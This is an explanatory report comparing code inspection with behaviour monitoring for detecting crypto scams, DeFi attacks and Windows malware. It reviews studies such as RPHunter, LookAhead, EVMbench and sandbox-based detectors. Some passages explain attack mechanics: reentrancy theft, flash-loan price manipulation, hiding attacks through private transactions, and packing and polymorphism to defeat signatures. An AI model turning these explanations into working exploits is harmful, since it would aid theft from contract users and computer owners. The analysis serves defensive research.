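Wu and colleagues also ran RPHunter on 9,528 tokens created on Ethereum in May 2024, later than the scams in its training data. It flagged 4,801. They checked a random sample of 247 flagged tokens with public source code and judged 23 to be false alarms, a precision of 90.7%. They did not check the tokens it didn't flag, so its recall in real use is unknown.

The precision of 90.7% is high partly because perhaps half of all new tokens on Ethereum are scams. If the sample was representative, about 450 of the 4,801 flags were wrong and about 4,350 were right. That leaves at most about 5,170 harmless tokens among the 9,528, so the detector flagged at least 8.6% of the harmless ones, nearly five times the 1.8% in the original test. If only 1% of tokens were scams, a detector with this false positive rate and 94% recall would have a precision of about 10%.

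Many of the scams the researchers examined were very short, with 108 lasting no more than a day. The creators of a token called MNHA blocked trading with its pool, then reopened it and drained the money, all within eight minutes of creating the token. According to Wu and colleagues, RPHunter identified the scam before the creators took the money. RPHunter takes about 21 seconds per token, nearly all of it to analyse the code. GoPlus, a widely used commercial scanner, can take more than five minutes on a new token.

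### When there is no malicious code to read

On Solana, a rival blockchain to Ethereum, all tokens run on one shared program that their creators cannot change, so there is no hidden function to look for. Fraud is still common. *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 76,469 rug pulls among 100,063 tokens from the first half of 2025, using only transactions and other blockchain records. When the researchers checked 382 of these by hand, the false-positive rate was 0.26%, or about one token.

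Static inspection still helps a little here, because it includes configuration. The creator of a Solana token can keep the right to freeze other people's tokens, and this setting is visible before anybody buys. But Chen and colleagues describe two other methods of fraud, withdrawing the pool's money and driving up the price before selling, and neither needs any unusual setting.

Chen and colleagues identified scams after the fact, too late to help anyone who had already bought. Li and colleagues tried to predict from a token's first five minutes of trading whether it would collapse within an hour. Using data on 6.4 million Solana tokens, they report that standard machine-learning methods worked well. However, they count a token as a rug pull if its pool loses nearly all its value or if people simply stop trading it. The second condition must include many tokens that failed without fraud.

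### Is a trading history harder to fake than code?

Huynh, Dau and colleagues accept that detectors based on code score higher, but they argue that supervisors should prefer transactions because they are harder for scammers to manipulate. A contract's creator can rewrite the code at almost no cost before releasing it, for example by changing how often each instruction appears, or can invent a new payout rule. The transaction record is permanent and other people add to it, and each fake transaction cost about $14.26 on average at the time. Their best model, using transactions alone, reached an F1 of 0.83 on 79 Ponzi contracts and 1,182 others.

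The argument is strongest against detectors that count instructions, as Ponzi-Warning does. SADPonzi, an earlier detector, instead compares a contract's logic with known types of Ponzi scheme, and it handled disguised code better in its developers' tests. But an expert has to describe each type in advance. *Towards Effective Detection of Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (2024) notes that some Ponzi contracts don't fit SADPonzi's patterns, and argues for classifying contracts by how they behave when they run.

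The cost of a transaction depends heavily on the blockchain. At $14.26 each, 500 fake transactions would cost $7,130. Chen and colleagues put the average fee on Solana at $0.00025, so the same 500 would cost about 13 cents. Even on Ethereum, some scammers pay for large numbers of transactions. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (2024) estimates that they spent about 13.4 ether a day on "address poisoning", in which they plant lookalike addresses in people's payment histories, hoping somebody will copy the wrong one.

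A scammer can also fake trades alone, since one person can open any number of accounts. The 2024 study of serial scammers describes a token called PUMPKIN, whose creator made a real profit of about 0.12 ether but seemed to make more than 7 ether in 37 minutes, because all the big buyers belonged to the creator's own group. The group got its money back when the creator emptied the pool, so the fake demand cost it little beyond the fees.

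Still, a scammer who adds fake trades to the record cannot delete the real deposits, and has to move the victims' money out at some point. This is true even when fees are low, and I think it is the strongest reason to keep watching transactions. It does not establish how early a detector could recognise the theft.

### What happens when scammers adapt

Jin et al. and Wu et al. tested their detectors on past scams, but not against scammers who were trying to evade them. In May 2026, *Smart Contract Security Beyond Detection* was still proposing an evasion test as a student project, using renamed or reordered code and manipulated transactions.

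Tests of related tools suggest that disguise can hinder both code analysis and transaction analysis, depending on what is disguised. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) reports that Mythril, an existing code analyser, still found the vulnerabilities in all 67 vulnerable contracts tested after their layout and data flow were disguised. Disguising the order in which a program's steps run is more effective and stops current tools from working properly. *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) covers contracts built for attacks, which are a different problem from scams. It reports that disguising on-chain features raised one detector's miss rate from 35% to 60% but did not affect a detector that didn't use those features.

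On this evidence, Ponzi-Warning's code part looks fragile, because adding instructions that do nothing would change its counts. RPHunter's robustness is harder to predict. Its rules are based on how data moves through the program, so they should still work when code is disguised in simple ways, but its learned model also uses sequences of instructions, which are easier to alter.

Scammers have adapted to detection rules based on transactions. Older detectors looked for one very large sale by the token's creator. In *How To Cook The Fragmented Rug Pull?*, Tran, Sohrabi and colleagues (2025) identified 105,434 Ethereum pools that fit a less conspicuous pattern, with smaller sales or sales from other accounts. The creator's account took part in 65% of the early cases but only 24% of those from 2024. These figures depend on the researchers' definition of a scam, and nobody has confirmed each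 case. Using several accounts also slows the scam, which gives a monitor more time to notice it. A single account finished selling in less than half a day on average, whereas groups of accounts took between 6 and 12 days.

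## Which gives earlier warning of attacks on DeFi?

In most DeFi attacks, an outsider exploits a flaw in a legitimate contract, whereas Ponzi schemes and rug pulls take people's money through contracts that work as their creators intended. A supervisor can look for the flaw in the victim's code, for the contract that the attacker puts on the blockchain to carry out the attack, or for the attack transaction itself.

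Inspecting the victim's code can give months of warning, but older automatic tools missed most of the flaws that attackers later used. The attack transaction is the most direct evidence, but more than half of attackers in one large sample hid it until it had taken effect. Inspecting the attacker's contract gives less warning than inspecting the victim's code, but more than watching for the transaction. Anyone can inspect the contract's code, and in most cases there are at least 100 seconds to do so before the attack.

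### Finding the flaw in the victim's code

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2024), Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five free tools on the smart contracts hit by 127 real attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion in total. The tools ranged from Solhint, which checks code against simple rules, to ConFuzzius, which runs a contract on large numbers of generated inputs. If the developers had used the tools and acted on the results, they could have prevented 11 of the attacks, or just under 9%, and saved $149 million. The static analyser Slither detected all 11, while three of the other tools detected none.

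All 11 attacks used the same kind of flaw, called reentrancy. Here is a contract that has it:

```
withdraw(customer):
    send(balance[customer], customer)
    balance[customer] = 0
```

Suppose the contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to an attacker. If the attacker's account is also a contract, receiving money makes its code run, and that code can call "withdraw" again. The first call has not yet reached the line that sets the balance to zero, so the contract sends another 10 ether. The attacker can repeat this until nothing is left. Setting the balance to zero before sending the money would prevent the theft.

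An analyser can find reentrancy flaws without knowing what a contract is for, because it only has to look for code that sends money out before updating the contract's own records. Slither caught 11 of the 13 reentrancy attacks in the set, but it also produced 69 other reentrancy findings. Chaliasos and colleagues did not check these one by one, but they argue that most must have been false alarms or harmless, since the contracts held millions of dollars and attackers had strong reason to exploit a real flaw.

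Most of the other attacks exploited mistakes that depend on a contract's purpose. In 42 cases the code lacked necessary logic or a check, and in 29 the attacker manipulated a price that the contract relied on. A lending contract, for example, may use the price in a liquidity pool to value a borrower's collateral. Suppose the pool holds 10 ether and 1 million tokens and keeps their product constant, like the one in the rug-pull example. An attacker who buys tokens with 90 ether receives 900,000 tokens and leaves 100 ether and 100,000 tokens in the pool, which makes each token 100 times as expensive. The attacker's tokens now appear to be worth 900 ether. If the contract lends half the value of the collateral, the attacker can borrow 450 ether against them and never repay it.

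The attacker does not need to own 90 ether, because DeFi offers flash loans, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.

Every contract in this example does what its code specifies. The mistake was to trust the pool's price, and none of the five tools had a rule against that. The tools had no rule for the flaws behind 95 of the 127 attacks, which caused 88% of the losses. Other tools can check a contract against rules that its developers write. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that these tools might have prevented 47 attacks, worth $1.1 billion. They did not test this, and the developers would have had to think of the right rule, a difficulty that also limits formal proofs.

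In the same study, 76% of the auditors surveyed spent at most a fifth of their working time on security tools. Auditors still mainly read the code themselves.

### Language models as auditors

Language models may do better than fixed rules because they can use names, comments and documentation to work out what a contract is supposed to do. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm presented EVMbench, which tests models on serious flaws from past audits (*Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). It had 120 flaws at launch, though OpenAI's page gives 117. An AI agent receives a contract's code and writes an audit report, and another model judges how many of the known flaws the report contains. In separate tasks, the agent repairs the code or attacks the contract on a private copy of a blockchain. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the agents have no internet access, so they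 cannot look up the original audit.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score when the benchmark launched, at 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws it was tested on and repaired 41.5%. Finding the flaws was the main difficulty. Models have improved considerably since February, so these scores probably understate what an AI auditor can do now.

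This is a large advance on the five older tools, although the two percentages are not directly comparable. Chaliasos and colleagues used flaws that attackers had exploited, many of which auditors had presumably missed, whereas EVMbench uses only flaws that auditors found. The detection score also measures only recall, so an agent would not lose points for reporting flaws that do not exist.

OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits, reviewed the benchmark and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. Four in 120 is too few to change the scores much. Dedaub, another audit firm, published a more recent test in November 2026, described in Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit*. The firm withheld eight of its own audit reports and had AI agents examine the same code. The agents caught some of the flaws and missed others.

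A missed flaw matters more to the defender than to the attacker, because an attacker needs to find only one. A contract with three serious flaws is still unsafe after an auditor has found two of them. Attackers can also use the same models to search contracts that are already on the blockchain, where nobody can correct the code. A defender who then learns of a flaw can at best pause the contract or persuade people to withdraw their money.

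### Why watching for the attack transaction often fails

On Ethereum, a transaction normally waits in a public queue until somebody adds it to the next block. A new block is produced every 12 seconds. A monitor that detects an attack in the queue can stop it by offering a higher fee to have its own transaction processed first. This is called front-running, and trading bots also do it to ordinary users, for example by buying a token just before a large purchase pushes up its price.

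To protect users from such bots, some services pass transactions privately to the people who assemble the blocks. Attackers now use these services too. *LookAhead* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 attacks on Ethereum and found that 80 of them (56.3%) involved private transactions. The share rose from 44.4% in the first half of 2022 to 77.8% in the second half of 2023. No monitor of the public queue could have seen these transactions before they took effect.

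A monitor also cannot interrupt most thefts halfway, because attackers usually put the whole attack into a single transaction, which either completes or has no effect. By the time the transaction appears in a block, the money is gone, though a monitor can still alert the owners of similar contracts.

### The gap between preparing an attack and carrying it out

To fit an attack into one transaction, the attacker usually has to write a contract that performs all the steps, put it on the blockchain, and then call it. The attacker can hide the call, but the contract's bytecode is public as soon as the contract exists. In the attacks that Ren and colleagues collected, more than 60% of attackers waited at least 100 seconds before using the contract.

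In July 2023, an attacker took more than $3 million from the DeFi service Conic Finance. The attacker used a variant of reentrancy in which one contract reads a figure from another that is halfway through an update. The attacker sent the transaction privately, so nobody could front-run it. But the attack contract had been public for 36 seconds by then, and its code contained the address of the victim, Conic's ETH pool, in plain form. The pool had an emergency function that let its owners shut it down.

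LookAhead, Ren and colleagues' detector, takes about 11 seconds on average to assess a contract. At Conic, this would have left about 25 seconds, or two blocks, to shut down the pool. A person who had to read an alert, check it and sign a transaction would probably have been too late. Ren and colleagues suggest that owners could let LookAhead shut down their contracts automatically, but then any false alarm could halt a legitimate service.

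Some attacks give no such opportunity. Of 506 attacks on various blockchains, 29 did not use an attack contract, and in another 37 the attack ran while the contract was being created. A warning is also less useful if it doesn't identify the victim. Only 54% of the attack contracts that Ren and colleagues studied revealed the victim's address in advance. For the rest, they propose a shared blacklist that would let DeFi services refuse calls from any contract LookAhead has flagged.

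Attackers may leave the 100-second gap between creating the contract and attacking only because so few defenders have used that time. If services began to shut down within seconds of a warning, more attackers would presumably do both in one transaction, as those 37 did.

### How LookAhead recognises an attack contract

LookAhead combines two models. One reads a condensed version of the contract's code, which lists its functions and the calls they make to other contracts. The other uses a set of measurements, several of which differ sharply between attack contracts and harmless ones:

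| Feature | Attack contracts | Harmless contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's money came from an anonymous source | over 70% | about 10% |
| Creator published the source code | 1.6% | over 85% |
| Code can receive a flash loan | over 60% | under 1% |
| Number of public functions | 10 or fewer in over 75% | 20 or more in over 75% |

Nearly nine in ten of the harmless contracts the researchers collected were tokens, and they left the tokens out of the test. The contrast in the test was therefore probably less sharp than the table suggests.

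The features in the first two rows concern what the creator did. To find the source of the money, LookAhead traces payments back from the creator's account to a known address, such as that of an exchange that checks its customers' identities or a "mixer", which pools many people's money to hide where it came from. LookAhead is thus partly a behaviour monitor, even though it classifies a contract before the contract has done anything. The three most influential measurements in its best single model were anonymous funding, unpublished source code, and the average number of token-related calls per function, the last of which comes from the code.

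LookAhead was trained on older contracts and tested on newer ones, a fairer test than the random splits used in many studies of scams. The code-reading model alone had an F1 of 0.72, the model based on measurements 0.86, and the two together 0.90, with a false positive rate of 0.16%. The combined results are consistent with LookAhead catching 65 of 75 attack contracts in the test set and raising five false alarms. With so few false alarms, the true rate could easily be half or double 0.16%.

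### From 0.16% to false alarms per day

Between June 2022 and June 2024, people created about 796,000 contracts on Ethereum through ordinary transactions, or roughly 1,100 a day. If LookAhead wrongly flagged 0.16% of them, it would raise nearly two false alarms a day, or about 640 a year. The 142 known attacks on Ethereum took place over a little more than four years, an average of about 33 a year. At 87% recall, LookAhead would catch about 29 of those 33, so about one in 23 of its alarms would be genuine.

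In the test, 93% of the alarms were genuine, because the test set had only about 40 harmless contracts for each attack contract. The example above has about 12,000. With the same recall and false positive rate, the F1 score would fall from 0.90 to about 0.08.

This estimate may be too pessimistic in one respect, because LookAhead can discard tokens and other standard contracts before classifying the rest, as Ren and colleagues did in the test. Such standard contracts made up 92% of their harmless contracts. If the same share held for all new contracts, about 85 a day would remain, with about one false alarm a week.

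But the test probably also left out the hardest cases. To be fairly sure that the harmless contracts were harmless, the researchers kept only those that at least 10 different accounts had used, which removed nearly three quarters of the total. The removed contracts must include many private trading bots, which usually serve a single owner. Attack contracts are similar, since 95% of them dealt with only one account.

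### LookAhead on live contracts

Ren and colleagues also ran LookAhead on new Ethereum contracts for 23 days in August 2024 and early 2025. It processed 23,463 contracts and flagged 129. Two weeks later, the researchers examined what the flagged contracts had done and confirmed that 26 had carried out attacks, a precision of 20%. Counting the other 103 as false alarms gives between four and five a day, and a false positive rate of about 0.44%, nearly three times the rate in the test. Some of these may not have been mistakes, since 67 of the flagged contracts were never used, and a few could have belonged to attackers who gave up.

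The 20% precision is much higher than the 4% in the calculation, mainly because attacks were more common than in the lists of known incidents. Those lists contain only slightly more attacks for a whole year than the 26 found in 23 days. Most of the 26 were small, with combined losses of just over $150,000, and attacks of that size rarely make the news. A supervisor who cares only about thefts of over $1 million would get the same number of false alarms but far fewer genuine ones.

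LookAhead warned before the attack in 24 of the 26 cases. In the other two, the contract and the attack appeared in the same block. Among six cases that the researchers describe in detail, the time between the contract's appearance and the attack ranged from 96 seconds to about seven hours, and LookAhead never needed more than 15 seconds to give its warning. Its recall in real use is harder to establish. It had flagged all four attacks of the relevant kind that security companies reported during the trial, but nobody examined the other 23,000 contracts.

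A security team can handle five or six alarms a day, but that is too many for a system that shuts down services automatically, unless their operators will accept several shutdowns for each real attack.

### What existing services achieve, and how attackers could respond

Forta, a network that monitors public blockchains and sends out alerts, already had a detector that identified attack contracts from bytecode alone, by counting short sequences of instructions. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the February 2023 version had a precision of 88% and caught 55% of the attack contracts. *SEASONED* (2025), which describes a newer detector that also uses only bytecode, reports similar results for Forta's detector, which caught 59%. Both results come from researchers' test sets, so precision is probably lower in a live service.

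SEASONED had an F1 of over 0.99. LookAhead reached 0.94 in the same experiment, compared with 0.90 in its own, but the new test set had only about three harmless contracts for each attack contract, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. LookAhead's precision and recall there imply a false positive rate of about 2.3%, some 14 times the rate in its own test. At 1,100 new contracts a day, that is about 25 false alarms daily. SEASONED raised practically no false alarms, but it was tested on only 1,196 harmless contracts. Even a perfect result on so few is compatible with a rate of 0.25%, or nearly three false alarms a day.

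The SEASONED experiments also tested evasion. The detector represents a contract as a network of instructions, linked by the order in which they run and the data they share. Adding irrelevant instructions at random left recall at 99%. Adding or removing links specifically to mislead the model reduced recall to 89% when 1% of the links were changed and to 51% when 5% were changed. A real attacker would find this harder, because they can edit only the source code, cannot control exactly how the network changes, and must keep the attack working.

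Ren and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could evade LookAhead by disguising their code or by funding the attack from an exchange that checks identities. Disguising code takes little effort, but using such an exchange could lead the police to the attacker, unless the account belongs to somebody else. This is a good reason to check the source of the money, even in a detector that mostly examines code.

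### Can a supervisor tell attackers from trading bots?

Most of LookAhead's false alarms in the live trial involved arbitrage, which means buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. Arbitrage bots keep prices consistent between exchanges, but they resemble attack contracts because they use flash loans, make many token-related calls and usually have private source code.

In *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024) tried to recognise bots from the behaviour of their accounts. They labelled 270 accounts by hand, 137 as bots and 133 as people, and calculated 83 measurements for each from about two weeks of transactions. Their best model was right 83% of the time. Useful clues included how evenly an account's activity was spread over the day, how often it sent transactions, and the highest fee it had paid. "Sleepiness",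 the longest pause in each two-day period averaged over the two weeks, also helped, because people tend to have long pauses when they sleep. A bot could also pause every night, but it would miss any profitable trades during that time.

The 83% has a confidence interval of 77% to 88%. The labels are also uncertain, because nobody knew who controlled the accounts and the two main annotators disagreed about 31 of them. A third person decided those cases.

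What a bot does matters more to a supervisor than whether it is a bot. Niedermayer and colleagues also trained a model to sort accounts into three kinds of trading bot and a fourth group for everything else, and it was right 77% of the time. It did best on bots that sell off the collateral of borrowers in default, classifying 93% correctly. It did worst on "sandwich" bots, which do the most obvious harm to other users by buying a token just before somebody else's purchase and selling it immediately afterwards, at that person's expense. It classified 68% of these correctly and 16% as arbitrage bots. All of this analysis needs a history of transactions, but most attack contracts are used only once.

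### When the owner has disguised the code

The code of trading bots is often harder to read than that of other contracts. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* examined 6,554 bots whose owners had not published the source code. About 12% needed special treatment because their code disguised the order of its steps. Such disguises were more common among the busiest bots. For six of the top ten, Gigahorse, a widely used tool that turns bytecode into a more readable form, could follow less than 10% of the code.

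Disguised bots usually calculate where to jump next only as they run, so that an analyser cannot determine which instructions follow. But Ethereum requires a marker at every permitted jump destination, whereas on most computers a program can jump to any address. The analysis tool SKANF lists all the markers in a contract, typically fewer than 200 for a disguised bot, and replaces each hidden jump with an explicit choice among them. This made all of the code readable for five of the six bots.

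LookAhead also depends on Gigahorse, so an attacker who used the same disguise could hide most of a contract's code from it, leaving mainly the information about the creator. SKANF's method could probably recover the hidden code, although Ren and colleagues did not test their detector on disguised contracts.

SKANF also improved code inspection by using behaviour. It looks for ways an outsider could steal a bot's money, but a complex contract has too many possible paths to try them all. It found 738 vulnerable bots without any records, and 1,046 when it started from the inputs in each bot's past transactions, which lead to code the bot really uses. It then proved 394 of these flaws by carrying out the theft on a private copy of the blockchain. An unused attack contract has no past transactions to start from, so this technique is better suited to protecting potential victims than to detecting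 attackers.

### AI agents that trade

Since late 2024, many DeFi projects have advertised AI agents that invest money on their own. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examines 10 prominent investment agents of different types, selected from more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label. Only three actively traded with pooled money. Two placed their users' money in passive schemes such as lending, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. The 10 were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole market.

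Four of the 10 had public blockchain addresses, so anybody can look up every trade they made. Yu and colleagues still could not establish whether software had made the trades or a person had approved each one. A transaction's digital signature proves that the account's key was used, but it is the same whether a program or a person used the key.

Inspecting the code would not have settled the question either. ElizaOS, a popular framework for such agents, is open source, but its ability to trade comes from optional add-ons, and operators do not have to reveal which ones an agent uses. To find out who is really making the decisions, a supervisor would need access to the operator's computers, including the agent's configuration and a log of who or what started each trade.

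## Why do malware studies disagree about whether code or behaviour is the better evidence?

Malware researchers have often compared code with behaviour and reached conflicting conclusions. One study found that behaviour was the better evidence, while another favoured code. A third found that behavioural detectors caught about 95% of malware in sandboxes but only about 17% on people's own computers.

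Malware studies disagree mostly because they tested different files and recorded behaviour in different places. Inspecting code works very well on malware that resembles known malware, while monitoring behaviour usually works better on new kinds. Both do much worse on files that have already got past other defences, which are the files a supervisor most needs help with.

### How antivirus software reaches a verdict

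Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, cite a count by the AV-TEST Institute of more than 30 million new malware strains and unwanted programs in the first half of 2026. Nobody can study that many by hand, so antivirus products run cheap checks first and apply the expensive ones only to files that are still undecided. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, describe the usual order. Suppose an employee receives a program as an email attachment:

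1. The product compares the file with blocklists of known malware and searches it for signatures, which are patterns of bytes or text that analysts have found in earlier malware.
2. If nothing matches, a learned static model estimates how suspicious the file is from features such as its size, the Windows functions it uses and how random its bytes look.
3. If the model is unsure, the employee can open the attachment, and a behavioural detector watches what it does.

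The first two steps are static inspection and the third is runtime monitoring. By the third step the program is already running, so if it is malware, the computer is infected and the product has to limit the damage. Running every file the first two steps couldn't classify in a sandbox first would take too long for someone waiting to open an attachment, so vendors use sandboxes mainly to study malware and train their models.

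Vhito and colleagues describe how analysts produce a new signature. The analysts check whether anyone has already reported the file, examine its code and run it, write the signature, make sure it doesn't match the wrong programs, and send it to customers. The first step of the pipeline cannot recognise the malware until the analysts have finished.

Malware authors can make signatures useless by changing the file without changing what it does. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the original when somebody runs it. Polymorphic malware changes its form from copy to copy. If the original contains the text "send password", one copy might move each letter forward by one place and store "tfoe qbttxpse", while another moves each letter by two and stores "ugpf rcuuyqtf". A signature for the original text matches neither copy, but both send the password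 when they run. (Real malware uses stronger encryption than this.)

The usual argument for watching behaviour is that a malware author can easily disguise a file, but a program that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere.

### A study in which behaviour did better

*A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis for Malware Detection* (Damodaran, Di Troia and colleagues, 2022) supported this argument with experiments that go back to about 2015. The experiments used hidden Markov models, which learn what sequences of events are typical of a malware family and score how well a new sequence fits. The sequences were either machine instructions or API calls, which are requests to Windows such as "create a file". The researchers extracted both kinds from each file's code, and again by running the file.

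The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malware file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the six families, API calls gave an AUC of 0.98 from behaviour and 0.92 from code, and machine instructions gave 0.91 from behaviour and 0.71 from code.

Behaviour's advantage was less general than the averages suggest. With API calls, code did slightly better on three of the six families, and nearly all of behaviour's lead came from two others, Harebot and Smart HDD, which had 95 files between them. The only harmless files were 40 programs that come with Windows, such as Notepad and Solitaire. A single false alarm among them is a rate of 2.5%, so the experiment could not show how either method performs at the low false-alarm rates that antivirus products need.

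Damodaran and colleagues also tested "hybrid" detectors, which learned from one kind of evidence and judged new files by the other, for example training on behaviour and scoring code. These were no better than detectors that used one kind throughout. Because the hybrids did not use both kinds at once, the result is not evidence against collecting both for supervision.

### A study in which code did better

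Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. They collected 67,000 malware files (100 from each of 670 families) and 16,611 harmless ones. They ran each file in a sandbox for up to five minutes, then trained the same type of model on features of the code, on recorded behaviour, and on both. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 18,000 malware files from 1,500 families that the models had never seen.

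| Evidence | F1, malware or harmless | F1, naming the family | Share caught in new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.957 | 0.848 | 81.5% |
| Behaviour | 0.926 | 0.704 | 89.8% |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.865 | 90.8% |

Code was better evidence than behaviour for known malware families, where adding behaviour made little difference, but behaviour was better for new families. Dambra and colleagues explain that static features can pinpoint known samples, whereas new malware often behaves like old malware even if its code looks different.

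The model that combined code and behaviour had a lower overall F1 than code alone because it did worse on harmless files, but it caught more malware. In a breakdown by type of malware, it caught 99% on average, compared with 97% for code and 92% for behaviour. It also caught the most in the test on new families and in a test on 16,500 files of unknown family, where it caught 98.5%. These two tests contained no harmless files, so they do not measure false alarms. The advantage depended on balanced training data. When a few families dominated the training set, the combined model caught only 64% of the malware in new families, while behaviour alone still caught 86%.

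Packing did not protect malware from the static model. At least 22% of the malware files were packed, but families with more packed files were no harder to detect. Packing hides a program's behaviour from a person reading the code, but the model only has to recognise the file. Common packers leave parts of a file untouched, and weak encryption with a fixed key turns one distinctive sequence of bytes into an equally distinctive one. RPHunter's code model probably recognised rug pulls similarly, by their reused templates. A packer designed to fool such models might work better.

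### A study in which laboratory results collapsed

Kaya and colleagues tested behavioural detectors on records that an antivirus vendor collected in 2018 from its customers' Windows machines, in over 100 countries, during ordinary use. They set each detector to flag 1% of harmless files.

| Detector learned from | Tested on | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox records | Sandbox records | about 95% |
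| Sandbox records | Real machines | about 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | about 49% |

These figures come from the best of three model designs. Because there were few malware samples, the researchers also used the test data to choose each model's settings, which may have made even the low figures slightly too high. On the other hand, the detector trained on data from real machines had only about 500 malware samples, and a vendor would have more. The share of malware it caught rose from 35% to 46% as the researchers increased the training data from a quarter of the set to all of it, so more data would probably help, but slowly.

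Behavioural detection can be worth having despite Dambra's finding that code beats behaviour and Kaya's low figures. The vendor's static checks had already failed to reach a verdict on every file in Kaya's study. For that vendor at that time, a behavioural detector that caught 49% was therefore catching malware that static inspection had let through. Kaya and colleagues could not test a static detector on the same files, because they had the behavioural records but fewer than 10% of the files themselves.

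Kaya and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which static checks catch 95% of all malware and behavioural detection catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If behavioural detection caught only 49% of the rest, the total would be about 97.5%, but adding it would still nearly halve the number of infections.

### How much of the drop comes from harder files?

Over 93% of the malware in Dambra's main collection had been flagged by at least 20 antivirus products. Much of the industry already knew these files, which favours a model that recognises familiar code. By contrast, all of Kaya's real-machine samples had got past the vendor's earlier defences.

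Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by giving each malware family the same share of their sandbox test as it had on the real machines. They kept the detector and the sandbox the same. The share of malware caught fell from 93% to 63%, so harder files account for about 30 of the 77 percentage points between the sandbox result and the real one. This may be an underestimate, because the files in each family that get past a vendor's defences are probably harder to detect than the rest.

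Much of the difficulty came from "generic" malware, which antivirus products flag but cannot assign to a family. It made up 24% of the malware on real machines but only 5% of the sandbox collection. Even in the sandbox, the detector caught only 38% of generic malware.

Many researchers leave out files on which antivirus products disagree, but a supervisor in real use cannot drop these difficult cases. When Kaya and colleagues dropped files that 1 to 19 products had flagged, the detector trained on real machines improved from 49% to 67%.

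The harmless files were harder to classify too. Among those from real machines, 7.8% came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were updates to its antivirus product. Such updates change sensitive parts of the system, as malware does, and the detector gave them suspicion scores about two and a half times the average for harmless files.

Static detectors have the same problem with hard files. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trained a static model on 2.6 million files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. The model caught 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The study also collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure of performance, fell from 0.997 to 0.572 on these files.

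Part of that drop came from a change in the share of malicious files, which was half in the ordinary test but only about 2% in the test with the missed files. AUC, which does not depend on that share, fell from 0.997 to 0.954. This is still a large change, since a harmless file looked more suspicious than a malicious one in 4.6% of pairs, up from 0.3%.

### What goes wrong between the sandbox and real use

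Harder files reduced the detection rate to 63%, but the rate on real machines was 17%. The rest of the drop has to do with where the behaviour was recorded.

Some of what the detectors learned was specific to one sandbox. Kaya and colleagues used two sandboxes, and in one of them the name "Spotify" appeared in the records of 3% of the training samples, probably because that sandbox had the music program installed. All of those samples were malware, so a model trained on that sandbox's records learns to treat the name as a sign of malware. On real machines, none of the programs whose records contained the name were malicious.

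Malware that recognises a sandbox causes a similar error, because it often stops at once and leaves a very short record. The detectors learned to treat short records as suspicious, which improved their sandbox results. On real machines there was no sandbox to trigger the stop, so short records were no longer a useful clue.

Harmless programs also behave differently in a sandbox than on a user's computer. The launcher for the Roblox game platform either updates a game or starts one, depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it downloaded an update, and in the other it wrote a log file and stopped. Neither sandbox recorded it starting a game, so a detector trained on those records had no example of the program doing its main job.

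Better sandboxes only partly solve the problem. Dambra and colleagues filled theirs with ordinary programs and documents, used a tool that counters common evasion tricks, and left out malware that did almost nothing. Even so, in more than half of the families, an average of 77% of the files had gaps in the most useful parts of the behavioural record. Families with more gaps were clearly harder to name but not significantly harder to tell apart from harmless files, so missing behaviour may explain less of code's lead in detection than one would expect. Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni (2025) note in *PFUZZER* that people still have to analyse malware by hand to find most behaviour that appears only on particular machines.

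A detector could also skip records that look unlike its training data. When Kaya and colleagues tried this, the detection rate on real machines rose to about 26%, but the detector had to skip 68% of the malware and 46% of the harmless programs. Training on records from real machines helped far more, but only an organisation that already monitors many machines has them. Researchers who test AI models before release face a similar gap between test results and real use.

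### One program behaves differently on different machines

Even records from real use may show only part of what a program does. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) covers 7.6 million runs of about 26,000 programs on 5.4 million computers. Kaya's real-machine records come from the same collection, so the two studies are not independent.

For each program, the researchers counted the actions in each run, such as creating a file or changing a Windows setting, and measured the spread of the middle half of these counts. The spread was 59 actions for the typical malware sample and 8 for the typical harmless program. An average run had about 150 actions.

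The Ramnit worm behaves differently on different machines. If it runs on a vulnerable version of Windows 7 without administrator rights, it exploits a flaw in Windows to gain more rights, and in doing so creates many mutexes (markers that programs use to coordinate). It does not need the exploit on another version of Windows or when it already has administrator rights. An analyst who saw it only on Windows 7 might write a detection rule based on the mutexes that would miss many infections.

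Observing a malware sample on a few more machines solves much of this problem. File names recorded on one machine were enough to recognise an average of 82% of a sample's runs elsewhere, and names from three machines were enough for 90%. Running the sample again on the same machine a few weeks later added less. These figures may be too optimistic for malware in general, because the study included only programs that had run on at least 10 machines, which excluded polymorphic malware that produces a different file for each victim.

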